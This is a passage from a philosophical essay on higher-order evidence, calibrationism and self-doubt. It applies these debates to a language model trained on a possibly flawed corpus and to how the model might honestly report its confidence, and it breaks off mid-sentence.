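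Level-splitters can answer that akrasia is sometimes plainly rational, as in Sophie Horowitz's dartboard case, which Ye describes. A dart lands on a grid, and the viewer can tell where it is to within one grid point up, down, left or right. Suppose it is at (3, 3) and that the five positions it could be in, given what the viewer can see, are equally likely. The claim that the dart is on one of the four points surrounding (3, 3) is true in four of those five positions, so the viewer's evidence supports it to 80%. But if the dart were on any of those four points, the viewer would have a different set of five possible positions, only one of which surrounds (3, 3), and the evidence would support the claim to 20%. The viewer should therefore be 80% confident of the claim and 80% confident that the evidence supports it only to 20%.

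Dorst (2018) argues more generally in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* that if people can rationally be unsure what opinions they should have, akrasia can be rational too. In Dorst's main example, an author is confident of a paper's thesis but remembers being overconfident about earlier ones. In one model of the case, the evidence warrants 70% confidence in the thesis but leaves a 25% chance that it warrants only 60%. The author's average estimate of the warranted confidence is then 67.5%, but the rational confidence is still 70%.

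These examples show that a general ban on akrasia is too strong, but they don't justify Anton's confidence in his dose. The dartboard viewer can work out in advance that the claim is true exactly when the evidence for it is weak, so weak support is no reason to doubt it. Medical evidence, by contrast, usually points to the right dose, so if Anton has misread it, he has probably chosen the wrong one.

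Lasonen-Aarnio has a better reply, which is to assess a belief separately from the habit behind it. Aisha's belief fits her evidence. But someone who keeps a belief despite strong signs of impairment has a bad habit, which will usually lead to false beliefs even if it leads to a true one here. This explains why Aisha's behavior looks reckless, but it leaves level-splitters with little advice for a pilot who wants to know what to do next.

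### Matching confidence to reliability

Christensen, a conciliationist, imagines friends who agree to split a restaurant bill equally. One calculates that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks that once they compare answers, both should give the two answers roughly equal confidence, even if $43 is correct.

Under Adam Elga's equal weight view, people who discover a disagreement should be as confident that they are right as they would have been before thinking about the question, if told the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose each friend gets 90% of such sums right, their errors are independent, and they never make the same error. The first friend alone will be right 9% of the time, the second alone will be right 9% of the time, and both will be wrong 1% of the time, so they will disagree 19% of the time. When they disagree,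 each friend should therefore be about 47% confident in each answer (9 out of 19) and about 5% confident that both are wrong.

The circumstances can include how absurd the other person's answer is. If the second friend had said that everyone owed $500, the first could reasonably conclude that the second had made a mistake.

In 2009, Roger White stated a more general rule, without endorsing it. If I draw a conclusion from any evidence, my confidence in it should equal my prior expected reliability about it. "Prior" means before going through the evidence, and "expected" means averaged over the levels of reliability that I think possible. The rule treats a person's reasoning like a thermometer, which should be trusted as much as its accuracy warrants. Under this rule, Aisha should be 50% confident that she has enough fuel, and Anton should be 60% confident in dose B. Views of this kind are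 called calibrationism.

Conciliatory responses depend on a principle that Christensen calls Independence, which forbids a person from relying on a piece of reasoning when assessing a challenge to it. Without this principle, Aisha could use her calculation to show that hypoxia had not affected it. It is harder to say how much a person can set aside and still have something left to judge with.

Kelly objects that Independence requires people to ignore evidence, since Aisha still has the readings and they still support her conclusion. Ye answers that someone who learns they have a brain disease that makes their hands shake uncontrollably has good reason not to use a knife, even if the knife is sound. Evidence is likewise a tool for forming true beliefs, and Aisha has reason to think that she cannot handle it properly, even if that reason later turns out to be misleading.

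The same reply applies to the Bayesian argument for staying at 99%. That argument conditions on the readings themselves. If Aisha sets the readings aside and conditions only on the fact that she reached a certain conclusion, then

P(enough fuel | she concluded "enough" at this altitude) = 0.5,

provided that both answers were equally likely at the start. The calculation is as Bayesian as the other one, and the dispute is over which description of her evidence she is entitled to use. Ye treats the charge of ignoring evidence and the conflict with conditional updating as the two main difficulties for calibrationism, and defends a version that discounts the suspect evidence in order to avoid them.

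### Whether good reasoning should still count

Kelly also objects that White's rule makes rationality too easy. Sliwa and Horowitz give Anton a colleague, Anna, who studies the same medical evidence, wrongly concludes that dose A is right, and hears the same story about mushrooms. By White's rule, Anton should be 60% confident of B and Anna 60% confident of A, and both are then fully rational, regardless of how well they reasoned about the medical evidence.

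The same point can be made without mushrooms, using a hypothetical person with a perfect record and no reason to doubt herself. Her evidence supports a claim to a degree of 80%, but for the first time in her life she misreads it and becomes 80% confident that the claim is false. Her confidence still satisfies White's rule.

Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose Evidential Calibration. If the evidence favors a claim over its negation, a person's confidence in the claim should equal the expected reliability of an educated guess that it is true. Anton and Anna should both be 60% confident of dose B, because the evidence supports that dose, so Anna is mistaken to be 60% confident of A. Neither doctor can bootstrap, because neither is ever more confident than the guess is expected to be reliable.

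Sliwa and Horowitz acknowledge that the principle, awkwardly, gives the same 60% whether the medical evidence supports dose B to a degree of 70% or 99%. They reply that even very strong evidence doesn't protect a conclusion from this kind of doubt. A long mathematical proof provides the strongest evidence there is, they argue, but a tired mathematician should still worry about having made a mistake.

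A more serious problem is that Anna cannot follow the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* observes that she has no way to discover that she should be 60% confident in dose B. If she could tell which dose the evidence supported, she would hardly need to consult her reliability. Anna can follow White's rule, but it excuses her mistake. Evidential Calibration identifies the mistake but doesn't help her correct it. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, argues that calibrationism has two versions, each with a serious problem.

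Christensen's more modest answer to Kelly, which I think is sufficient for White's rule, is that responding properly to one piece of evidence does not make a person rational overall. Anna responded well to the news about the mushrooms but badly to the medical evidence, so Anton is still the more rational of the two.

### A rule that tells people to doubt it

Philosophers also disagree about the conciliatory view itself. Suppose a conciliationist learns that half of the philosophers who are as well informed as she is reject the view. The view then implies that she should become much less confident in it. But if she no longer accepts it, she loses her reason for lowering her confidence, so she returns to her original belief and has to start again. The view can also imply conflicting responses when someone challenges both it and another belief at the same time.

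Elga's solution is to exempt the rule from its own scope. He argues that any fundamental method of forming beliefs has to recommend itself, which makes the exemption less arbitrary. Anyone following a method that recommended a rival would have to do two incompatible things. Other philosophers suggest that the proper attitude to a disputed philosophical theory is weaker than belief, so there is no belief for the rule to undermine.

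Christensen instead denies that the loop starts. A person can be bound by a rule while doubting it, just as a driver who is unsure of the speed limit is still subject to it. The conciliationist should lower her confidence in the rule but keep following it. She will then hold some beliefs whose rationality she doubts, which is a mild form of akrasia. That would be a problem for someone who rejected level-splitting because all akrasia is irrational, but less so for someone who rejected it because of bootstrapping. Doubting the rule while following it does not help Anton manufacture a good track record.

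### Base rates

Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, objects instead that calibrationism commits the base-rate fallacy by overlooking how likely a claim was to begin with. Suppose that 90% of pilots on Aisha's route have enough fuel, and that a pilot with hypoxia is right half the time whether or not the fuel is sufficient. Her calculation should then not affect her confidence, because it is no better than a coin toss. She should be 90% confident that she has enough fuel, not 50% as calibrationism implies.

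The difference remains when the calculation is worth something. If pilots at her altitude are right 60% of the time in either case, a conclusion of "enough" should give her a confidence of

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.93.

If she had concluded "not enough", she should be only about 14% confident that the fuel was insufficient, although a simple reading of the calibration rule would give 60%.

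Calibrationists can accommodate this point by defining "reliability" as how often pilots are right when they reach this particular conclusion on this kind of flight, which already includes the base rate. According to Bradley, Isaacs accepts that base rates can be left out when a claim starts at 50% and reliability is uniform, as in many of the standard examples. In other cases, correcting for the base rate changes the result enough to reverse the answer.

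### Recalibrating the pilot

Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, offers a rule that adjusts the pilot's original confidence using her calibration curve, which gives the objective probability of a claim for each level of confidence she might have in it. If she is 99% confident in a claim, and claims she holds with that confidence have an objective probability of 70%, her new confidence should be 70%. Roush derives the rule by assuming that a rational person's probabilities are coherent and match what the person takes the objective probabilities to be, and that the person updates by conditional probability. The rule can also raise her confidence if the curve shows she has been underconfident.

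Dawid considered recalibration incoherent for a forecaster who had already taken the past record into account when setting a probability. Aisha had not yet taken her altitude into account when she arrived at 99%, so his objection does not apply to her in the same way.

A pilot rarely knows her calibration curve, so Roush extends the rule to uncertain evidence:

new confidence = P(reliable) × original confidence + P(unreliable) × probability if unreliable.

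Roush's pilot is at 10,500 feet, where half of all people are supposed to get hypoxia, so the chance that her original confidence was reliable is 50%. If it was unreliable, she has no idea in which direction or by how much, so the objective probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and she uses the average of 50%. Her new confidence is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745.

| Original confidence | Chance that it was reliable | New confidence |
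|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60% | 79.4% |
| 99% | 50% | 74.5% |
| 99% | 30% | 64.7% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | any | 50% |

The result is higher than the 50% that White's rule gives Aisha because Aisha knows that pilots at her altitude, including the unaffected ones, are right only half the time, while Roush's pilot knows only that half of them are affected. If the affected half do no better than chance and the others are right 99% of the time, the overall rate is 74.5%, and the two rules agree.

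The likely direction of error matters too. Suppose hypoxia makes pilots optimistic, so that when an affected pilot concludes that she has enough fuel, she is right only 20% of the time. The 50% in the last term becomes 20%, and the new confidence falls to 59.5%. Anna could follow Roush's rule because it doesn't require anyone to know what the readings really support. But the rule requires a figure for reliability, and the pilot's answer can be no better than that figure.

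### Plans to follow and plans to make

Schoenfield offers an explanation of why the steadfast and conciliatory answers are both attractive. We can judge a plan by what happens when people carry it out perfectly or by what happens when they adopt it and do their best. For someone who has to leave home at 10:30 but always runs late, the best plan to carry out perfectly is to leave at 10:30, but the best plan to adopt may be to leave at 10:00.

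Brier scores, where lower is better, show the same split in the hypoxia case. One plan is to give 99% to whichever answer the readings support, and another is to give 50% to each answer.

| Plan | Score if pilots carry it out perfectly | Score if pilots at Aisha's altitude try to |
|---|---|---|
| 99% for the answer the readings support | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 50% for each answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Steadfastness is by far the better plan for pilots who succeed in following it, but it is the worse plan to make, because half the pilots who adopt it will put 99% on the wrong answer. *Best Laid Plans* points out that standard accuracy arguments favor steadfastness because they assume the rational plan is the one with the best expected accuracy for someone who succeeds in following it. This assumption ignores the possibility that hypoxia will prevent a pilot from doing so.

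Much of the disagreement therefore comes from asking different questions. Steadfasters describe what flawless reasoning from the evidence would produce, while conciliationists describe a policy for people who may have reasoned badly. Bradley similarly distinguishes two senses of "ought". If a man has good reason to think his glass contains gin, but it contains petrol, he ought to drink it in one sense and ought not to in another. In the same way, Bradley argues, the steadfast rule is true as a standard of correct reasoning, and White's rule is true as advice to someone deliberating from the judgments she already has, which is the sense that matters for the pilot in the air.

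Horowitz has two objections to Schoenfield's account. First, if the consequences of making a plan determine whether it is rational, then "have a sandwich before reasoning" might be a requirement of rationality, because hungry people make more mistakes. Second, the best plan to make could differ from person to person, so there may be no general case for lowering confidence. The second point seems right, but it is not obviously a defect in the account, because a person who tends to ignore real warnings probably should make a different plan from a person who panics at false ones.

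How much a calibrating plan helps depends on the estimate of reliability. If people put confidence c on conclusions that are right a fraction r of the time, their expected Brier score is

r(1 − r) + (c − r)²,

and the last term is the cost of miscalibration. For pilots who stay at 99% when they are right half the time, it is 0.24. Pilots who drop to 50% when they are in fact right 99% of the time pay the same price. The figure for Aisha's altitude could come from comparing pilots' conclusions with the fuel actually in their tanks.

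## Doubt that covers every source at once

A learner that knows the world only through a corpus has no independent way to check its conclusions. If it learned that the corpus was systematically wrong, that would affect almost everything it believes. How it should respond depends partly on whether the discovery shows that its evidence is bad or that its reasoning is.

### Bad evidence and bad reasoning

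The red-lit wall and Aisha's flight illustrate this contrast, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Richard Feldman. A person who learns about the red light can still recognize that a wall looking red is generally a reason to believe it is red, and that the belief was a proper response until then. Aisha can't recognize the same things about her answer, because she has to wonder whether the readings ever supported it.

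Learning that a corpus is false seems at first like learning about the red light. Suppose a reader has no opinion about a claim until a textbook affirms it, and current textbooks are right about such claims 95% of the time. The reader then learns that the book is 40 years old and that books of that age are right only 70% of the time. The reader's confidence should fall from 95% to 70%, but nothing they learned suggests a mistake in their reasoning.

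Even a steadfast believer has to accept this, because the age of a textbook bears on a claim even for someone who knows exactly what the book says. Aisha's altitude, by contrast, has no bearing on the fuel once she knows the readings. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) uses the examples of an outdated biology textbook and brainwashing to argue against Ronald Dworkin's view that people with good reasons for a belief can ignore doubts about how they came to hold it. The textbook is the weaker example, because Dworkin could reply that an outdated book was never a good reason for the belief.

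But unlike the reader of the textbook, a language model learned to reason from the same text that gave it its facts. Pretraining adjusts a single set of parameters, which hold both what the model has learned about chromosomes and its standards for what supports a chromosome count. A model trained on the biology of 1955 might have learned that agreement among dozens of laboratories settles a question, and that anyone who counts 46 has probably prepared the cells badly. It would then judge any news about its corpus by standards learned from that corpus, so in this respect it is more like Aisha than like someone looking at a wall.

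Aisha's altitude gave a colleague on the ground no reason for doubt. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, finds the same pattern with a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. This pattern helps tell the two situations apart. If several models read an old article, news that the article is unreliable bears on all their conclusions about it, but news that one model was trained on corrupted text bears only on that model's conclusions, even if the article is accurate.

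Joshua DiPaolo noticed another difference, which the encyclopedia also describes. The red light undermines the belief that the wall is red but not the belief that it isn't, whereas hypoxia threatens whatever the pilot concludes. Similarly, news that journals hide failed antidepressant trials weakens the belief that a drug is effective but not the belief that it is useless. News that the corpus is wrong in some unknown way threatens every conclusion, as hypoxia does.

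Specific news about a source is therefore ordinary evidence, which a learner can handle by updating, or by using the noise-rate formula if it knows the rates. Vague news about a model's training text is more like hypoxia, and philosophers will disagree about it as they do about Aisha. A language model will often be in the second situation, because it usually cannot tell which documents a belief came from.

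### The upbringing analogy

People also get their standards of reasoning from sources they did not choose. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with the belief that a friend's new baby is a boy. Remembering that the baby is called Owen helps to explain this belief and also justifies it, whereas an upbringing may explain a belief without justifying it. Vavova calls such a factor an irrelevant influence, meaning that it affected the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

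Vavova's main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what they mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he probably accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

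An influence of this kind can't always be a reason for doubt, because every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it. Vavova proposes that such an influence matters when it makes error probable and not merely possible. In one of her cases, people watch a video, study some data on pet therapy, and become convinced that the therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then reveal that half of the participants were shown subliminal cues in the video that led them to misread the data. A participant can't reason that because pet therapy works and they believe it works, they weren't in that half. The experimenters could conceivably have been primed at some time too, but they have no particular reason to think so and needn't worry.

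By this standard Cohen should have worried, because he thought the two schools equally good at training philosophers, and at least one of them was misleading its students. If he had known that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic than Oxford's, he could have suspected that Harvard students were more likely to be copying their teachers, and he could have kept his belief.

The language model talkie, trained on text from before 1931, and its modern twin are in a similar position to Cohen's two groups of students. If talkie had been trained on the twin's web pages, it would presumably give 46 as the number of human chromosomes. But Cohen's worry depends on both groups having had the same arguments, and the two models were trained on different texts. Anyone who knows the dates of those texts has a good reason to prefer the later texts on chromosomes. Talkie's corpus provides no such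 reason, because it contains nothing about what biologists found after 1930.

Vavova reports White's view that worries about upbringing are really worries about disagreement. On this view, Cohen is troubled because intelligent people at Harvard think otherwise, or would if they existed. If that were right, a corpus in which every writer agreed would be much less worrying. Vavova replies that a lack of dissent is no comfort when a dictator has brainwashed a whole population. The chromosome count supports her, because near-unanimity among biologists made the error harder to notice.

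Another way to dismiss the worry is to appeal to permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one response rational. Two models with different priors might then give different answers without either being irrational. Vavova points out that an influence can be evidence that a belief is false, as well as evidence that it is irrational. This is enough to answer the permissivist when the goal is calibration to the truth, because a perfectly rational learner with a bad corpus will still be miscalibrated.

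### Two rules for independent reasons

The principle of Independence tells a learner what to set aside when it assesses its own reliability, but Christensen notes that by itself it says nothing about changing one's mind. It needs a second rule for what to do with the assessment. Christensen contrasts two such rules for disagreement, and Vavova extends them to evidence of error in general:

- **Strict rule:** lower confidence unless there is good independent reason to trust the belief.
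- **Lenient rule:** lower confidence only if there is good independent reason to distrust it.

The strict rule leads to skepticism, though it sounds like ordinary caution. Suppose a learner is checking whether its corpus is right about the melting point of iron. The evidence might be that chemists repeat their measurements, referees check papers and foundries depend on the figure, but the learner got all of this from the corpus. Once it sets the corpus aside, it has no reason to trust anything, so under the rule it must lower its confidence in melting points, capitals and sums alike. The same would happen with a perfectly accurate corpus, since the rule applies even when there is no sign of error.

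A learner that gave 50% to every claim and its negation would still be calibrated, like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. But its Brier score would be 0.25, which is worse than the 0.09 of a learner that gave 90% to claims of which 90% were true. It would have ignored what the corpus got right to avoid being misled by the errors.

Vavova and Christensen therefore prefer the lenient rule. Vavova imagines one friend who remarks that we might all be brains in vats, and another who admits to flipping a coin yesterday to decide whether to put you in one. The first friend has only mentioned a possibility that was always there, but the second has given you evidence that there is a 50% chance you are in a vat. Only the lenient rule treats the two remarks differently.

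The drawback of the lenient rule is that it misses some very large errors. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose beliefs form an upside-down pyramid, all resting on the analytic–synthetic distinction. To assess that belief independently, he would have to set aside all his beliefs, leaving him no basis for judging himself unreliable. The rule therefore lets him keep them. It would also let a model trained on an entirely fabricated corpus keep its confidence, just as it would a model trained on a good one. Vavova accepts that the rule gives no guidance about error on this scale, and does not present that as reassurance.

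The pressure to revise weakens gradually as the doubt covers more sources. When the doubt concerns published antidepressant trials, the learner can use what it has read about the regulator's files. When it concerns all of medicine, the learner can still reason from publication habits in other sciences. When it concerns all reports of observations, the learner has only mathematics and logic, which are little help in estimating how often people misreport what they see. Christensen thinks the pressure should weaken in this way, because a narrower independent basis usually gives weaker reasons. In his example, a man in a foil hat announces that nearly everyone is deluded. The man disputes almost everything that others could use to assess him, yet his claim shouldn't trouble them much. But under this rule alone, a forger who corrupted every subject would also provoke less doubt than one who corrupted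 a single field.

When the lenient rule requires a change in belief, it may not specify which change. Under Vavova's version, people should revise "insofar as you can", because nobody can correct for an influence without knowing how it worked. In one variant of the Cohen story, a chef at one of the two universities has been sprinkling the food with a drug that causes false beliefs. Cohen learns that there is a 50% chance he ate it, but not which of his beliefs it affected or in which direction. A learner has the same problem if it knows that its corpus is unreliable but doesn't know the noise rates.

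Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. The worry is still a reason to try to settle it. For a language model, this is mostly a reason for its developers to check, since the model on its own could only consult the same text again.

The lenient rule is the better guide to when confidence should fall, because a learner can use it to distinguish a suspect corpus from a sound one at least sometimes. But a learner that follows the rule faithfully can still be wrong.

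### Elga's argument about whole domains

Adam Elga argues that doubt about an entire domain tends to undermine itself. To conclude that all their moral beliefs are unreliable, people would need reasons that do not depend on morality. But without any moral beliefs, Elga thinks, they have too little left to judge whether anyone, including themselves, is reliable about morality. They can therefore doubt only some of their moral beliefs at once. Even then, individual moral beliefs are often fairly safe, according to Elga, because other, unquestioned moral beliefs support them.

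Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* discusses a related argument that evolution gives us scientific reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken. One difficulty for this argument is that someone who has set aside all their moral beliefs can no longer tell whether evolution pushed those beliefs toward the truth or away from it.

Christensen thinks that setting a domain aside leaves more to judge by than Elga supposes. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related questions. Elga says that once Ann sets these questions aside, there is no fact about how reliable she takes Beth to be. Christensen answers that Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, which may be enough for some assessment of Beth's reliability. He also thinks Elga's account has trouble explaining why the pressure to revise fades gradually, since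 either there is a fact about Ann's opinion of Beth's reliability or there isn't.

Whether a corpus can be checked against outside records depends on the domain. Morality may have no such records, but medicine has several, so a learner can set aside every claim about which drugs work and still know how many trials were never published. The claim that neighboring beliefs protect a single belief is harder to accept, because the studies that agreed humans have 48 chromosomes supported one another in this way and were all wrong.

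Some philosophers conclude that nothing could justify a learner in doubting all of its reasoning, because it would have to use that reasoning to reach the doubt, which seems self-defeating. The encyclopedia describes a further problem for this view, which is that doubt comes in degrees. If a learner can have good reason to doubt a tenth of what it believes, or half, it is hard to say at what fraction this stops being possible.

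An example from Christensen shows how little outside information can make a difference. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and that the other 1%, from a careless publisher, are right only 1% of the time. You know that yours comes from a good publisher, and you compare it with a stranger's. If the two disagree on one yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. If they disagree on 17 questions in a row, the stranger almost certainly has one of the bad almanacs, and your confidence should rise above 99.9%.

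All of this depends on knowing the publisher. If your almanac were as likely to be a bad one as the stranger's, you would stay at 50% on which was wrong, whether they contradicted each other once or 17 times. Likewise, many contradictions between two corpora show that at least one is badly wrong, but to tell which, a learner needs to know something about how the texts were written.

### Unreliable and anti-reliable faculties

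*I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of news about a faculty such as memory or eyesight. We might learn that the faculty is unreliable, meaning that it doesn't track the truth very well, or that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to be wrong more often than right.

People who learn that a faculty is unreliable should hold the beliefs it produces less strongly and give them up more readily, depending on how unreliable it is and how good their other sources are. An anti-reliable faculty, one that is wrong more often than right, raises a stranger problem. Suppose you learn that whichever answer you favor on a certain kind of yes-or-no question is wrong 80% of the time. You are 70% confident of "yes", so "yes" now seems to have only a 20% chance of being right. But then you favor "no", which by the same reasoning seems to have only a 20% chance. The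 reversals stop only at 50%, where you favor neither answer. According to a summary of their paper, Egan and Elga conclude that suspending judgment is the only stable response. They hold that it can be reasonable to count someone else as an anti-expert but never oneself.

A learner can, however, coherently regard its corpus as anti-reliable. If a source is wrong about 80% of the yes-or-no questions in some field, the learner can believe the opposite of each answer with 80% confidence. Here the two noise rates add up to more than one. The learner cannot then coherently suppose that these reversed opinions are mostly wrong as well. It can use bad evidence in this way only if it can judge that evidence with reasoning the corpus did not also corrupt.

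Philosophers have constructed cases in which even suspending judgment doesn't help. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* discusses Earl Conee's example of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state if and only if they are not in it. A neurologist who knows that the device works puts it on. If she believes her brain is in the state, she is wrong. If she suspends judgment, she doesn't believe it, so her brain must be in the state, and she can work that out.

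Conee thought the subject could reasonably decline to draw the conclusion. Roy Sorensen considered that a low standard of rationality and said she should instead refuse to believe the device works on her, however strong the evidence. Raleigh offers a case that Sorensen's reply doesn't cover, the thought "I am not in this total current mental state", where "this" refers to everything in the thinker's mind, including the thought. The thinker can deduce from the thought alone that a belief in it would be unstable, so there is no evidence about a device to reject.

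Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disputes Egan and Elga's conclusion for "agents like us", describing cases in which real people become more rational by counting themselves as anti-experts. This might be possible because a person can have both a strong hunch and a considered opinion of that hunch, whereas a coherent believer has only one probability for each claim. A hypothetical driver whose sense of direction is usually wrong may be unable to stop feeling that the hotel is on the left, but may still do well to turn right. A language model can, in a sense, do the same, since its output probabilities and its written statements about its reliability need not agree.

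### How much error a coherent believer can expect

Egan and Elga also prove bounds on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are about a subject. One simple bound follows because a coherent believer's average confidence in a set of claims equals the share of those claims it expects to be true.

Suppose a believer gives 90% to each of 100 claims, and let F be the number that are false. Each claim has a 10% chance of being false, so

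expected value of F = 100 × 0.10 = 10.

This holds whether the claims are independent or correlated. Let d be the probability that at least 50 of the claims are false. Those cases contribute at least 50 × d to the expected value of F, and the other cases can't reduce it because F is never negative. Therefore 50 × d ≤ 10, and d is at most 20%. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits the probability that a nonnegative quantity is much larger than its average.

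The believer can reach the limit by assigning an 80% chance that all the claims are true and a 20% chance that exactly half are false, without knowing which half. Each claim then has a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance of being false, as required.

The same reasoning works in the other direction. If the believer thinks there is a 30% chance that at least half of the claims are false, it must expect at least 0.3 × 50 = 15 false ones, so its average confidence can be no higher than 85%. In general, if c is the average confidence and d is the chance that at least a fraction f of the claims are false,

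d ≤ (1 − c) / f, and equivalently c ≤ 1 − d × f.

| Average confidence | Greatest chance that at least a quarter are false | Greatest chance that at least half are false | Greatest chance that all are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 95% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 85% | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 70% | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The earlier learner, whose answers were either all true or all false, reached the limit in the last column, with 95% confidence in each answer and a 5% chance that all of them were wrong. Dawid's theorem is much stricter for forecasts whose outcomes the learner sees, and rules out long-run miscalibration.

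The limit does not stop anyone from admitting some errors. Someone who is 90% confident in each of 100 independent claims should be more than 99.99% sure that at least one is false. But they must also put the chance that half are false at less than 1 in 10²³, because 50 separate failures would have to coincide. To take seriously the possibility that its corpus is systematically wrong, a learner has to treat the claims in it as connected, so that one hidden fault could make many of them false together.

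Coherence also doesn't determine which number should change. A learner that gives 90% to each claim and 30% to the possibility that at least half are false could become coherent by lowering its average confidence in the claims to 85% or by lowering the 30% to 20%. Under the lenient rule, it would lower its confidence in the claims only if the 30% rests on something independent of them, such as a random check in the same field.

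## What an honest report of confidence should contain

Suppose a model's evidence supports a claim at 95%. Its developers randomly sampled similar claims to which the model also gave 95%, checked them against something outside the corpus, and found that 70% were right. A user now asks the model how sure it is of the claim.

### One claim, three reports

A steadfast model would report 95%, because the evidence about the claim supports that figure. A calibrationist model would report 70%, its expected reliability on claims of this kind. A level-splitting model would report 95% but add that it may have misjudged the evidence, since it has been right only 70% of the time at that level of confidence.

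The difference matters when the user has to make a decision. Suppose the user gains one unit by acting on a true claim and loses five by acting on a false one. Acting is then worthwhile only if the probability that the claim is true exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. A user who is told 95% expects to gain 0.95 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.70 units, and so acts. If only 70% of such claims are true, that user loses an average of 5 × 0.30 − 0.70 = 0.80 units per claim. A user who is told 70% doesn't act and loses nothing.

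The level-splitting report gives the user both figures and leaves open which one to act on. Without other information, the user should act on the 70%, which is the model's actual record. The report works because the user can make the choice that the model declined to make. An AI agent that acts on its own conclusions has no user to choose for it, and it would lose 0.80 units each time if it relied on its 95%.

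But reporting only 70% discards information. Suppose the model's evidence supports a second claim at 70%, and claims with that much support turn out to be right 70% of the time. A calibrationist model would report 70% for both claims. If the user then learns that the sources for both are sound, their confidence should rise toward 95% for the first claim but stay near 70% for the second. A report such as "70%, though my evidence taken at face value supports 95%" preserves the difference. A calibrationist can give this report without contradiction, because only the 70% expresses the model's confidence.

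The user also needs to know where the 70% comes from. If the developers checked only 50 claims, the margin of error is 13 points. If they used an answer key drawn from the corpus, the 70% could be as wrong as the 95%.

### Alternatives to one number

A model can give separate figures for different possibilities about its sources. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the sources behind a claim are sound, in which case the claim is 95% likely to be true. If they are unsound, the claim is 30% likely to be true. Its overall confidence is

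0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885.

Users who know more about the sources can substitute their own figures. For example, someone who thinks the sources are as likely to be unsound as sound would get 62.5%. Users can also check the figures against the model's record. If the soundness of the sources varies from claim to claim, the figures imply that at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of such claims are true, however bad the unsound sources are. If only 70% have been true, at least one of the two figures needs to be revised.

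The mixture is especially useful when several claims share the same sources. If a user relies on ten such claims, there is a 9.5% chance that at least half are false, nearly all of it from the possibility that the sources are unsound. A user who heard only "88.5%" for each claim and treated the claims as independent would put that chance at 0.3%.

When a model cannot assign a probability to the soundness of its sources, it can report its confidence as a range. Suppose the corpus affirms every true claim of a certain kind and an unknown share of the false ones, and the model is 95% confident in such claims because the corpus affirms 95% of them. By the noise-rate formula, the share of these claims that are true could be anything from 0 to 95%. If an outside check shows that the corpus affirms between 50% and 85% of the false claims, the range narrows to between 67% and 90%.

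The first range is too wide to use, as critics of ranges object, but the second is not. A user who needs more than 60% confidence can act on any figure from 67% to 90%. If the user needs 83%, the range doesn't settle the decision, but it shows that the decision depends on how often false claims appear as true in the corpus, so a further check could be worthwhile.

For questions with many possible answers, a model can give a short list, as in list-decodable learning. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme instead replace an uncertain answer with a vaguer one. A model unsure which US city is the largest might answer "possibly Los Angeles" or "60% Los Angeles", or decline to answer. It could also give the vaguer answer "a coastal city", which is true whether "largest" refers to population (New York) or area (Sitka, Alaska).

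Their method groups a model's sampled answers by meaning, as the measure of semantic confidence does. It starts with the most common answer and adds others in order of similarity, forming larger and larger sets. A language model then writes a single claim to cover each set, and the researchers use questions with known answers to choose how vague the claims must be to keep errors below a given limit. The vaguest claim is "I don't know", which covers all possible answers. By answering less specifically, a model with 7 billion parameters made fewer factual errors than the much larger GPT-4o on a set of hard questions.

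This guarantee depends on the known answers being correct. It also requires the model's samples to vary. A model trained on the biology of 1955 would have answered nearly every time that humans have 48 chromosomes, so its samples would have added little to the list. A vague answer such as "between 40 and 50" would have been true, but the samples would not have varied enough to prompt it.

The simplest alternative is to state what the figure depends on, as in "95%, assuming the published trials are representative". This is easy to understand and distinguishes the claim from one that the trials support at only 60%. But it leaves out how likely the assumption is to hold. A user who thinks that likelihood is 90% can conclude only that the claim is between 85.5% and 95.5% likely to be true, because the report gives no figure for the case where the assumption fails.

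Abstention avoids false precision but can withhold useful information. If acting on a true claim gains one unit and acting on a false one loses one, a user who hears the model's answer and knows that such answers are right 70% of the time gains an average of 0.40 units by acting on it. If the model abstains to protect another user who has more at stake, the first user loses that gain, even though the second could have protected herself if she had known the 70% figure. Abstention is more defensible when the model's information could not affect any reasonable decision.

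### Hedges attached to everything

If a model attaches a warning such as "my sources may be wrong" to every claim, the warning appears as often with true claims as with false ones. By Bayes' rule, it therefore cannot change the probability of any claim relative to the others. The warning may still correct a user who trusted the model too much in general, but the model only has to give it once for that purpose.

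A hedge is informative about a particular claim if it appears more often with false claims than with true ones. Suppose 70% of a model's claims are true, and it hedges 20% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. A hedged claim is then true with probability

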